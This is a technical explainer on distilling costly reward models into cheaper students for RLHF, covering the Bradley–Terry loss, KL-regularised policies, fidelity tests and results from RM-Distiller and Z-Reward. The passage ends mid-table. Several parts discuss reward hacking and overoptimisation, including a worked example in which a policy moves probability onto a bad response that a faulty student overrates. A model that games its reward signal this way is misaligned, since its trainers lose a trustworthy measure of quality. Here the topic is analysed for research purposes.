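# Reward-model distillation: replacing a costly preference model with a cheaper reward signal for fine-tuning

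## Background: reward models, distillation and how fidelity is measured

Reward-model distillation trains a student model to reproduce the judgements of a teacher model that takes more compute to run. Developers can then fine-tune a language or image model against the student. Both the teacher and the student are reward models, which take a prompt and a response and return a score for how much people, or some stand-in for people, would prefer that response.

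Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses scores of this kind. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and the model under training (the policy) then learns to write responses that score highly. The reward model has to score every response the policy writes during training, so a run that samples 16 responses to each of 100,000 prompts needs 1.6 million scores. A judge that writes 500 words of reasoning before each score would have to write 800 million words, quite possibly more than the policy wrote. Developers want scores from large models and reasoning judges because these are often the most accurate available, but running them at this scale is expensive, so developers look for a cheaper model that reproduces their scores.

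How good a copy has to be depends on how scores turn into a trained policy, and that takes a little mathematics.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual training data for a reward model are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the annotator chose and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. Getting from choices to scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

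$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, an annotator picks either with probability 50%. A score gap of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

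$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

Both formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, as the researcher Nathan Lambert notes in his online course on RLHF (*Lecture 2*). A reward score therefore has no natural zero. The most common design is a scalar reward model, in which the developer adds a small final layer to a language model. This layer outputs one number after the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the model needs a single pass over the response. The alternative is a generative reward model, a language model that receives the response with instructions to assess it, writes an assessment, and ends with a score or a verdict.

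Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-Distiller* that the Bradley–Terry loss uses only which of two responses the annotator preferred, not how strongly. A slight preference and an overwhelming one therefore produce the same label. The loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so a single label on a pair sets no limit on that gap.

### From scores to a policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer wants a policy that scores well without drifting too far from where it started. The starting point is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that already follows instructions. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away:

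$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution, which Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, write as

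$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes each response's old probability, multiplies it by an exponential in its score, and rescales. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 2.7, and eight extra points multiply it by almost 3,000.

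Some student errors are therefore harmless. If the student overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the policy is exactly the same as with the teacher, because the constant is absorbed into $Z(x)$. If its scores are all half the teacher's, the policy is the one the teacher would produce at twice the $\beta$, and the developer can correct this by tuning $\beta$. Uneven errors are damaging, especially large overestimates, because the policy depends exponentially on the score.

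Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, which has far too many possible responses, so training methods approximate the solution by sampling. Three come up repeatedly in work on distilled rewards:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the value model, which learns alongside the policy. PPO also clips each update, so that no single batch can move the policy far.
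- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, estimate that this roughly halves memory and compute, though GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and each sample needs a score.
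- Best-of-n sampling does no training at all. The policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

### Knowledge distillation, and soft against hard labels

The term "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a paper on compressing a large classifier, or an average of many classifiers, into one small enough to deploy. The original model is called the teacher. The paper's central observation is that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A soft label consists of all the teacher's probabilities, so it keeps this information, which is lost in a hard label ("BMW").

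The probabilities a network gives to wrong answers are often too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore flattened the distribution by dividing the network's raw outputs (its logits) by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities, and they trained the student at the same temperature. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

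They also showed that, at high temperature and with centred logits, distillation reduces to minimising the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits. This applies to reward models too. The Bradley–Terry probability is the logistic function of the score gap, so the score gap is the logit, and a student that matches the teacher's score gaps matches its logits.

Suppose a teacher scores three responses 2, 1 and −1. Hard labels show that the first response beats the other two, but not that it beats the third by more. Soft labels give it a 73% probability of beating the second and a 95% probability of beating the third. If $p$ is the teacher's probability and $\Delta$ is the student's score gap, the soft-label loss is $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. This loss is smallest when the student's gap equals the teacher's, whereas the hard-label loss keeps falling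 as the student's gap grows.

Lambert's *Lecture 7* separates the technical meaning of distillation, matching a teacher's full output distribution, from the colloquial one, training a weaker model on anything a stronger model produced. Much reward-model work fits the colloquial meaning. Zhou and colleagues describe the common recipe, in which a large language model marks which of two responses is better and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model is then fitted to these hard labels.

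### Three ways to make a reward cheaper

The most obvious way to save resources is to use a smaller reward model. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) describes two reward models, each built on a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained to predict the scores that very large teacher models gave to written-out reasoning. The teachers then do not have to run during reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the most resources.

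Another way to reduce compute is to generate fewer tokens, whatever the size of the model. In *Z-Reward* (2026), a paper on scoring images, the teacher writes out its reasoning and then gives a probability to each possible score. The student learns to output the same probabilities directly, with no reasoning text. Its training loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution, so the teacher's probabilities are soft labels in Hinton's sense.

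Alternatively, the developer can compute the scores once, in advance. Fisch and colleagues run the reward model over a fixed set of responses before training the policy. The work splits easily across machines, and scoring a finished response is much faster than generating one. Because the teacher runs over the data only once, it can be as large as the budget for one pass allows. However, only responses already in the dataset have scores, so any new responses the policy writes during training have none.

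These savings can be combined, but each may reduce fidelity in a different way. A small model may lack the capacity to represent the teacher's judgement, and a model that skips the reasoning may be wrong in the cases where reasoning changed the teacher's verdict.

"Reward model distillation" refers to two different procedures. Zhou and colleagues train a small scorer on a large model's judgements, then use it to guide the policy in the usual way. Fisch and colleagues train the policy directly on reward scores, using a squared loss on the differences between scores, so the policy is itself the student and no separate scorer takes part in the training.

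### Four tests of fidelity

The easiest check on a student is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks in the same order as the reference labels. This measures agreement with the teacher if the labels are the teacher's own judgments, and correctness if they are verified facts about which response is better. The two can differ because a student can be right when it disagrees with its teacher.

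Public benchmarks measure correctness. RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected in *RM-Bench* that such benchmarks often take the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench they had the same model write both responses in most categories, put subtle errors into the bad one, and produced each in a short, a long and a formatted version. In one of their examples, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but only lowered its score to 4.47, and a longer false version scored 4.66. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the nearly 40 models they tested, ranked 89.0% of pairs correctly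 when style favoured the right answer, but only 46.6%, which is below chance, when style favoured the wrong one.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor in which models must pick the one right response out of four, and they score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Here too, more expensive models are not always more accurate. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1%, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% as a judge.

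A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling rather well, but those of PPO only roughly. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-n results across 113 reward models. When they tested 17 with PPO, the score separated the poor reward models from the rest, but then the relationship flattened out. High scorers often failed to help when their base model differed from the policy's. The other evidence is weaker and less encouraging. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the trained policy's performance, against 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models, and neither figure is statistically significant. Experiments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on RewardBench.

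Pearson correlation between scores is a fuller test than accuracy because it also reflects how far apart the student's scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated a large reward model as ground truth and compressed its scores without changing any ranking. The resulting reward model had 100% accuracy but very little spread between responses. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with this reward model than with others whose accuracy on the policy's own outputs was about 60 to 66%. They attribute this to how policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO learn from differences in reward between likely responses. When those differences are tiny, the gradient nearly vanishes. They first rescaled all the reward models to a common range, so differences in units don't explain the effect. Rank correlation would have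 missed the problem because the rankings were perfect. Pearson correlation can detect this kind of distortion, though it too ignores a uniform change of scale.

Held-out pairs usually don't come from the policy, so agreement on what the policy writes during training is a separate test. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on varying mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. The model trained on no policy responses ranked 76.2% of the public pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the pairs written by the policy. The model trained only on policy responses ranked 63.0% and 66.0% correctly, respectively. The first model looks far better on the usual benchmark, but in these experiments reward models of that kind guided training poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy finds bad responses that score well. The pairs in the second test also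 change during training, because each update changes the policy's responses.

Developers ultimately care about the quality of the trained policy. Testing it means training one policy on the student and another on the teacher, then comparing the two, which requires running the teacher throughout training, as the student was meant to avoid. The comparison measures fidelity to the teacher if the teacher scores both policies, but if people or independent tests score them, the policy trained on the student could in principle score higher.

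### Four responses, one bad score

A small example shows how a student can pass the tests that need little compute and fail the one that needs a lot. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. The reference policy writes A, B and C with probability 0.33 each and D with probability 0.01. The teacher scores them 2, 1, −1 and −3, so D is both rare and the worst. The student matches the teacher's scores on A, B and C but gives D a 5. Putting these numbers into the exact solution with $\beta = 1$ gives the following.

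| Response | Reference probability | Teacher score | Student score | Probability after training on teacher | Probability after training on student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 2 | 2 | 70.5% | 49.4% |
| B | 33% | 1 | 1 | 25.9% | 18.2% |
| C | 33% | −1 | −1 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| D | 1% | −3 | 5 | 0.01% | 30.0% |
| Mean teacher score | 0.63 | | | 1.63 | 0.24 |

Before training, the student appears to match the teacher very closely. They agree on the order of two responses drawn from the reference policy about 98% of the time, or 97% if pairs that contain the same response twice are excluded. In a test set of 500 such pairs, only about ten would include D. The correlation between the two sets of scores, weighted by how often each response occurs, is 0.81, which is lower but not alarming.

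Training on the student then moves 30% of the policy's probability onto the worst response. The mean teacher score falls from 0.63 to 0.24, whereas training on the teacher would have raised it to 1.63. A developer who watched only the student's scores would see the average rise from 0.71 to 2.65. Repeating the agreement test on the new policy's responses would reveal the failure, because agreement has dropped from 98% to 58% and the correlation from 0.81 to −0.82.

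If the student had instead scored D correctly and given B a −3, the error would have done little harm, because the policy would have mostly stopped producing B, a decent response, and shifted to A, which is better. Training pushes the policy towards responses the student overrates, even ones that were rare at the start.

The strength of optimisation matters as much as the student's error. At $\beta = 2$, which penalises moving away from the reference policy more heavily, training against the same faulty student puts only 7% of the probability on D. The mean teacher score rises to 1.01, short of the 1.30 that training against the teacher would give. At $\beta = 0.5$, D gets 91% and the mean falls to −2.58. Researchers call this overoptimisation and have fitted scaling laws to it for reward models of different sizes. Best-of-n sampling is gentler because it can select D only when D is among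 the draws. With 16 draws, that happens 15% of the time, and the mean teacher score is 1.26.

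## RM-Distiller: training a 3B scorer on a large language model's judgements

The standard way to distil a reward model is to fit a small scalar model to a large language model's hard (binary) labels. In a typical recent case, *Codifying the Judge* (2026) fitted the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to GPT-4's verdicts on 20,000 pairs. It then replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of 80 automatically written programs, at roughly a fiftieth of the API cost. The new student scored 3.6 to 4.1 points higher on RewardBench, depending on the dataset. If programs can replace GPT-4 here, the binary labels probably conveyed only a small part of GPT-4's judgement.

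RM-Distiller, which Zhou and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps the same kind of student and tries to pass on more.

### What binary labels leave out

In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the teacher reads a question and two answers and rates each answer from 1 to 10, without explanation. Developers who follow the standard recipe keep only the order of the two ratings, although keeping the numbers would take no extra work.

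*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used such ratings to train reward models on soft targets. Each target was GPT-4's rating gap, scaled by a tuned constant and passed through the logistic function. These models ranked pairs slightly better on RewardBench than ordinary reward models did (74.6% against 73.3% at 7 billion parameters, 65.7% against 63.6% at 2 billion). The difference was clearer in best-of-n sampling. With ordinary reward models, the quality of the selected answers peaked at 64 draws, and with the 2-billion model it fell slightly by 256. With soft targets it kept improving. The strength of preference therefore mattered most when the scores were used for optimisation, which is how developers use them.

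Some earlier methods also used graded preferences instead of binary labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant with AI feedback, a language model chose between responses (A) and (B), and the preference model learned from the normalised probabilities of the two options. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists two other ways to get a graded preference from a language model: averaging repeated verdicts and asking for a number. RM-Distiller uses the second, which also works when the teacher's API doesn't return probabilities.

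### Building the training pairs

The procedure starts from 10,000 instructions and goes as follows.

1. Several language models answer each instruction. The teacher rates the answers, which gives a preferred and a rejected answer with a score for each.
2. The teacher explains why the rejected answer is worse and rewrites it. The prompt tells it to keep the structure of the original and to change as little as possible. The rewritten answer and the original rejected answer form a new pair.
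3. The teacher scores its own rewrite. It sees the history of the edit and the score it gave the rejected answer, and it uses the same 1-to-10 scale.
4. A filter drops rewrites that changed nothing, along with those that scored less than 3 points above the original.
5. The student trains on the surviving pairs together with the original ones.

The rewriting step matters because answers from two different models differ in many ways, such as length, tone, formatting and correctness, and a student can learn to rank them by any of these. A rejected answer and its light edit differ in little besides what the teacher fixed, so the student has fewer other differences to learn from.

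Step 3, which Zhou and colleagues call self-calibrated scoring, deals with a side effect of step 2. When the teacher rates two nearly identical answers without the context that it wrote the second to improve on the first, it often gives them the same or almost the same score, so the pair has no usable gap. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, a student trained on edited pairs scored without this context reached 75.8 on RewardBench, compared with 75.7 for a student trained without edited pairs. Self-calibrated scoring, which includes the context, raised the figure to 78.7. However, part of the resulting gap may reflect the teacher's confidence in its own edit.

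The filter did much less. Zhou and colleagues tried minimum gaps from 0 to 4 points, and RewardBench accuracy stayed between 79.0 and 80.2.

### The loss

For each pair, the student's score gap should equal the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} = \Big(\big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big]-\big[s_T(x,y_w)-s_T(x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the student's score and $s_T$ is the teacher's rating. If the teacher rated the answers 8 and 5, the loss is zero when the student's scores are 3 apart and grows as the gap moves above or below 3.

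Zhou and colleagues compared their method with several others that use the teacher's ratings. One, from the Llama 2 reward model, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but first subtracts the teacher's gap from the student's. This pushes the student's gap to be at least as large as the teacher's, and the loss keeps falling as the student's gap grows further. Another turns the teacher's gap into a soft label. Its loss is lowest when the two gaps match, but it penalizes errors only weakly when the teacher's gap is large, because the logistic function is nearly flat there. For example, if the student's gap is 3 points too small, the soft-label loss is 0.50 above its minimum when the teacher's gap is 3, but only 0.04 above when the teacher's gap is 6. The squared loss is 9 in both cases.

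Fitting rating gaps directly also means that the student's scores are in rating points. In a Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 3 means a 95% chance of being preferred, but a gap of 3 points on a 10-point rating scale doesn't correspond to a particular probability. The developer therefore has to choose $\beta$ to suit the rating scale.

The last part of RM-Distiller is a generative regulariser. A scalar reward model starts as a language model, and training it only to output scores can erode its knowledge of language. The regulariser adds two loss terms, next-word prediction and the KL divergence from the teacher's token probabilities, to keep the student predicting text as the teacher would. GPT-4o does not expose those probabilities, so only the first term applies when it is the teacher. A weight of 0.2 worked best for each term.

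### Why gaps and scale matter

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the teacher scores 2, 1 and −1 and a student scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The student ranks every pair correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. If the reference policy writes each response a third of the time and $\beta = 1$, the exact solution from the previous section gives the policy that each set of scores produces. The last two columns show that policy's value under the teacher's KL-regularised objective and the scores' average Bradley–Terry loss on the three binary labels.

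| Scores used for training | Resulting probabilities | Teacher's objective | Loss on binary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Student: 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 36.7%, 33.2%, 30.1% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Student × 10: 3, 2, 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Student × 100: 30, 20, 10 | over 99.9% on the first | 0.90 | under 0.001 |
| Teacher: 2, 1, −1 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% | 1.25 | 0.16 |

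The student's scores are so close together that the policy barely moves, gaining about a sixth of the improvement that training on the teacher would bring. Multiplying every score by ten preserves the ranking and recovers about 95% of that improvement. The best multiplier, about 13, gives 1.24. No multiplier can recover the last 0.01 because the student's two score gaps are equal, while the teacher's second gap is twice its first.

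Binary labels don't specify how large the student's score gaps should be. The ×100 student has the lowest binary-label loss in the table, lower than the teacher's own scores would get, but its policy is worse than the ×10 student's because that policy has collapsed onto one response. The squared loss on gaps is zero only when the student's gaps match the teacher's. It averages 4.1 over the three pairs for the original student and 0.67 for the ×10 student.

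A developer could fix the original student by lowering $\beta$ to 0.1, which has the same effect as multiplying the scores by ten. But the same $\beta$ applies to all prompts, so no single value works if the student compresses its scores on some prompts and spreads them out on others. Training on binary labels doesn't prevent this.

### What GRPO does to the scale

The training algorithm may rescale the scores anyway. GRPO's group normalisation turns the student's 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 into 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and it does the same to 3, 2 and 1, so compressing the scores tenfold has no effect under GRPO. The teacher's 2, 1 and −1 become 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. The student's remaining error is in the relative gaps between scores, which leave the middle response at 0 instead of the teacher's 0.27.

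Dividing by the group's standard deviation, however, removes information about how much the answers differ in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of rewards, {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55}, which become identical after normalisation even though the answers in the first group differ far more. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses in a group, only the sign of the difference remains, which amounts to a binary label. A teacher's gaps then help to rank responses, but the policy receives no information about which prompts have large differences in quality. Many PPO-style implementations instead normalise over each minibatch, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If a minibatch mixes responses to many prompts, this removes the overall scale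 but keeps the difference between prompts with wide gaps and prompts with narrow ones.

Some experiments suggest that the lost information is worth keeping. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division from GRPO runs with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, from 57.0% to 61.2%. The paper's explanation is that when the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and the division scales that noise up to the size of a real difference. The division made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* also found faster improvement without it, in a single diagnostic run. But dropping it can hurt when training combines several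 rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a model learning to call software tools was rewarded separately for correct calls and correct format. It produced the right format 76% of the time with the division and 0% without it.

### Benchmark results

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct once with GPT-4o as the teacher and once with the open model Qwen3-14B. They started from the standard recipe and added the components one at a time.

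| Student trained with | GPT-4o teacher, RewardBench | GPT-4o teacher, RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B teacher, RewardBench | Qwen3-14B teacher, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | 70.3 | 55.9 | 71.8 | 56.7 |
| Squared loss on score gaps | 72.7 | 57.3 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| Gaps and edited pairs | 76.8 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 61.5 |
| Gaps, edited pairs and regulariser (RM-Distiller) | 79.5 | 61.1 | 80.2 | 62.7 |
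| Binary labels, 1,000 instructions | 50.3 | 48.1 | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| RM-Distiller, 1,000 instructions | 76.1 | 59.9 | 76.4 | 60.2 |

Replacing binary labels with score gaps accounts for about a quarter of the total gain with GPT-4o and a little under half with Qwen3-14B, on both benchmarks. The rest comes from the edited pairs and the regulariser. These shares could change if the components were added in a different order.

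The regulariser's contribution seems the least certain. With GPT-4o as teacher, a weight of 0.2 on the text-prediction term raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.8 to 79.5, but a weight of 0.3 lowered it to 76.0. Zhou and colleagues chose the best settings from trials on RewardBench and RM-Bench, the same benchmarks they use for the headline results, so those results are probably slightly inflated.

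Training on edited pairs helped on the part of RM-Bench where style favours the wrong answer. The student trained on GPT-4o's judgements got 13.6% of these pairs right with binary labels, 19.0% with gaps and 34.6% once edited pairs joined the training set. Adding the edited pairs also lowered accuracy on the pairs where style favours the right answer, from 90.9% to 79.8%, as expected if the student was relying less on style. The finished student still picks the wrong answer about two times in three when style favours it, which is worse than chance.

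With only 1,000 instructions, the student trained on GPT-4o's binary labels drops to chance on RewardBench, while RM-Distiller loses 3 to 4 points. RM-Distiller gets more training signal from each instruction, which matters most to a developer who needs a reward model for an unusual domain. In a test on Arabic, with 10,000 instructions and Qwen3-14B as teacher, RM-Distiller reached 85.4%, compared with 72.2% for binary labels. The best general-purpose reward models Zhou and colleagues tried, each with 8 billion parameters, reached 83.2%.

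The paper also lists the teachers' own scores on two further benchmarks. EvalBiasBench tests whether a judge is misled by superficial features such as length or a confident mention of familiar facts. IFBench tests whether a judge detects that a response broke part of an instruction.

| Judge | EvalBiasBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Student of GPT-4o, binary labels | 30.0 | 50.2 |
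| Student of GPT-4o, RM-Distiller | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.0 | 54.2 |
| Student of Qwen3-14B, binary labels | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Student of Qwen3-14B, RM-Distiller | 63.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 44.4 | 36.9 |

On EvalBiasBench, binary labels from GPT-4o made the small model worse than it was with no reward training. Even a mostly accurate teacher makes some labelling mistakes, and a student trained only on the labels can match most labels with a crude rule such as "longer is better". RM-Distiller recovers much of the loss but stays 11 to 13 points behind its teachers. It still does poorly on length items, where the student of GPT-4o got 17.7% right, up from 5.9% with binary labels, while GPT-4o itself got 44.1%. The category is small, and the student percentages fit 3 and 1 correct answers out of 17.

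On IFBench the student beats both teachers, so agreement with the teacher is not a reliable measure of correctness here. When judging directly, the teacher assesses each response once and quickly, whereas the student trained on thousands of contrasts in which the teacher had worked out what was wrong and fixed it.

### Reinforcement learning against the student

For the main test of the reward signal, Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ordinary dialogues. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from models distilled from GPT-4o. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. They ran PPO, GRPO and DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, and used 8 responses per prompt for GRPO and DAPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected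 for response length. The starting policy scored 8.9.

| Algorithm | HH-RLHF, binary labels | HH-RLHF, RM-Distiller | ShareGPT, binary labels | ShareGPT, RM-Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14.3 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| DAPO | 18.3 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 20.2 |

RM-Distiller leads in all six comparisons, by 1.9 to 2.7 points. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, it leads by about 1.5 points on the strictest measure. These margins are modest compared with other differences in the table. Under GRPO on HH-RLHF prompts, the student trained on binary labels achieves 80% of the improvement over the starting policy, and switching from PPO to GRPO gains more than switching from one student to the other.

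Exact gaps should help less under GRPO, which discards differences in scale between prompts. The lead over binary labels is slightly smaller with GRPO than with PPO on both datasets, but DAPO does not fit this pattern and the differences are too small to be conclusive. Zhou and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only with the full method, so we cannot tell whether the policies improved because of the score gaps, the edited pairs or the regulariser. Their settings list the KL loss as switched off for all three algorithms, so the trade-off in the three-response example applies only loosely to these runs. Clipping, a small learning rate and a limited number of steps kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

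All the trained policies write much longer answers than the starting policy, with average lengths of 1,927 to 2,584, up from 1,017. The students' weakness on length probably contributed, and AlpacaEval's length correction can only partly compensate for it. The students also trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, while the policy could write up to 4,096, so the longest answers were longer than any the students had learned to score.

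GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge on these benchmarks, so a policy trained to match its preferences should score well whether or not people prefer the answers. The only human evaluation was a customer-service test in which five experts scored a Qwen-3-8B policy's answers on a 5-point scale across 1,000 samples. The policy's score rose from 3.1 to 3.4 with the student trained on binary labels and to 3.5 with RM-Distiller.

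No reported run, in the main text or the appendices, trains a policy with GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B scoring responses during reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore show that training against one student gives a better policy than training against another, but not how much either student loses compared with its teacher. A score of 20.1 could be nearly all of what GPT-4o's direct judgement would have achieved, or half of it. A run with Qwen3-14B should have been feasible, since that model has less than five times the student's parameters and only has to output a number. Other groups have trained policies directly against a large judge.

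Training the student took about 3 GPU-hours. If each of the 10,000 instructions yields one pair, the teacher makes about 30,000 calls in all, because it rates each pair, rewrites the rejected answer and scores the rewrite in separate calls. A GRPO step with 256 prompts and 8 responses each needs 2,048 scores, so a teacher scoring responses directly would pass 30,000 calls after about 15 steps. This comparison is rough because the rewriting calls are longer than the others, but a full run lasts far more than 15 steps, so distillation still saves teacher compute.

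### Transferring attention instead of scores

A reward model can also learn from a teacher that makes no preference judgements. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, notes that a scalar reward model reads text in one direction and scores the two responses separately, so it never compares them word by word. The teacher is DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that reads a pair of texts together and in both directions. Zang first trained it to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, learns from ordinary preference labels plus a penalty on the distance between its last-layer attention maps (the weights that show how strongly each word draws on the others) and DeBERTa's. Training takes about 5% longer per batch, and scoring needs no extra compute. GPT-4o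 compared policies trained with PPO against this student with policies trained against a standard reward model. Leaving out ties, the student's policies won 61% of comparisons on helpfulness, 66% on harmlessness and 62% on summarisation, with 100 samples in each of five rounds. Average RewardBench accuracy rose from 64.8% to 68.1%. The method somewhat improves a reward model of a given size but doesn't make a costly one cheaper, because the teacher is the smaller model and supplies no preference judgements to copy.

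## Z-Reward and RM-OPD: copying a reasoning judge's verdict or its reasoning

The teacher in RM-Distiller rated answers without explaining its ratings. Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring are often more accurate, but they are awkward to train against because they are slow and their written scores have no gradient. A scalar reward model computes a score from an image in one continuous calculation, so a developer can work out how a slight change to each pixel would change the score and use that to train the image generator. A judge that reasons has to choose words along the way, and each choice interrupts the continuous calculation that the gradient depends on.

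The break also makes the judge itself harder to train, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain for judges of generated video in *Think, then Score*. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the judge is to write each token, which affects the score only indirectly. If the whole text gets a single reward, it is also hard to tell whether the reasoning or the final number was at fault. Their model, DeScore, writes its reasoning, and then a small added layer turns the video and the reasoning into one number. That layer learns directly from preference pairs, which makes training steadier. But DeScore still writes its reasoning for every video it scores, so it takes no less compute to run.

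Distillation can remove a judge's reasoning or keep it. In *Z-Reward* (June 2026), Alibaba's Z-Image team trained a small model to copy a reasoning judge's scores without the reasoning. In *RM-OPD* (October 2026), Su, Pan and colleagues trained a model to copy the reasoning.

### A teacher that scores in probabilities

Z-Reward evaluates images generated from text prompts. Human annotators score each image from 1 to 5, in half points, on four dimensions: how well it matches the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. They use a guide with 15 to 20 example images for each score in each dimension. They also compare images made from the same prompt and adjust scores by half a point to separate those of similar quality. A reward model can't easily do the same, because the guide's images alone would take up about 300,000 tokens and the model is usually given one image at a time.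 It has to learn the guide's standards during training instead.

The teacher is Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that reads both images and text. It receives a prompt $p$, an image $I$ and a dimension $d$, writes its reasoning $\rho$, and then gives a probability to each possible score $s$. Its score for the image is the mean of that distribution:

$$\mu = \sum_{s} s\; q(s \mid p, I, d, \rho)$$

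The team trained the teacher with an extension of GRPO. The model samples several judgements of each image, and a judgement gets a higher reward the closer its mean score is to the annotators' score, and the closer the gap between two images for the same prompt is to the annotators' gap. Two supervised losses train the score probabilities and the gaps directly, so the model doesn't have to learn the scoring scale by trial and error. The target for the gap is fixed, as in RM-Distiller. On the team's test set, the teacher trained with the extended method agreed with people on 89.6% of image pairs, compared with 86.0% for one trained with plain GRPO.

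The mean matters because the written score is coarse. Suppose the teacher gives two images these probabilities:

| Image | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
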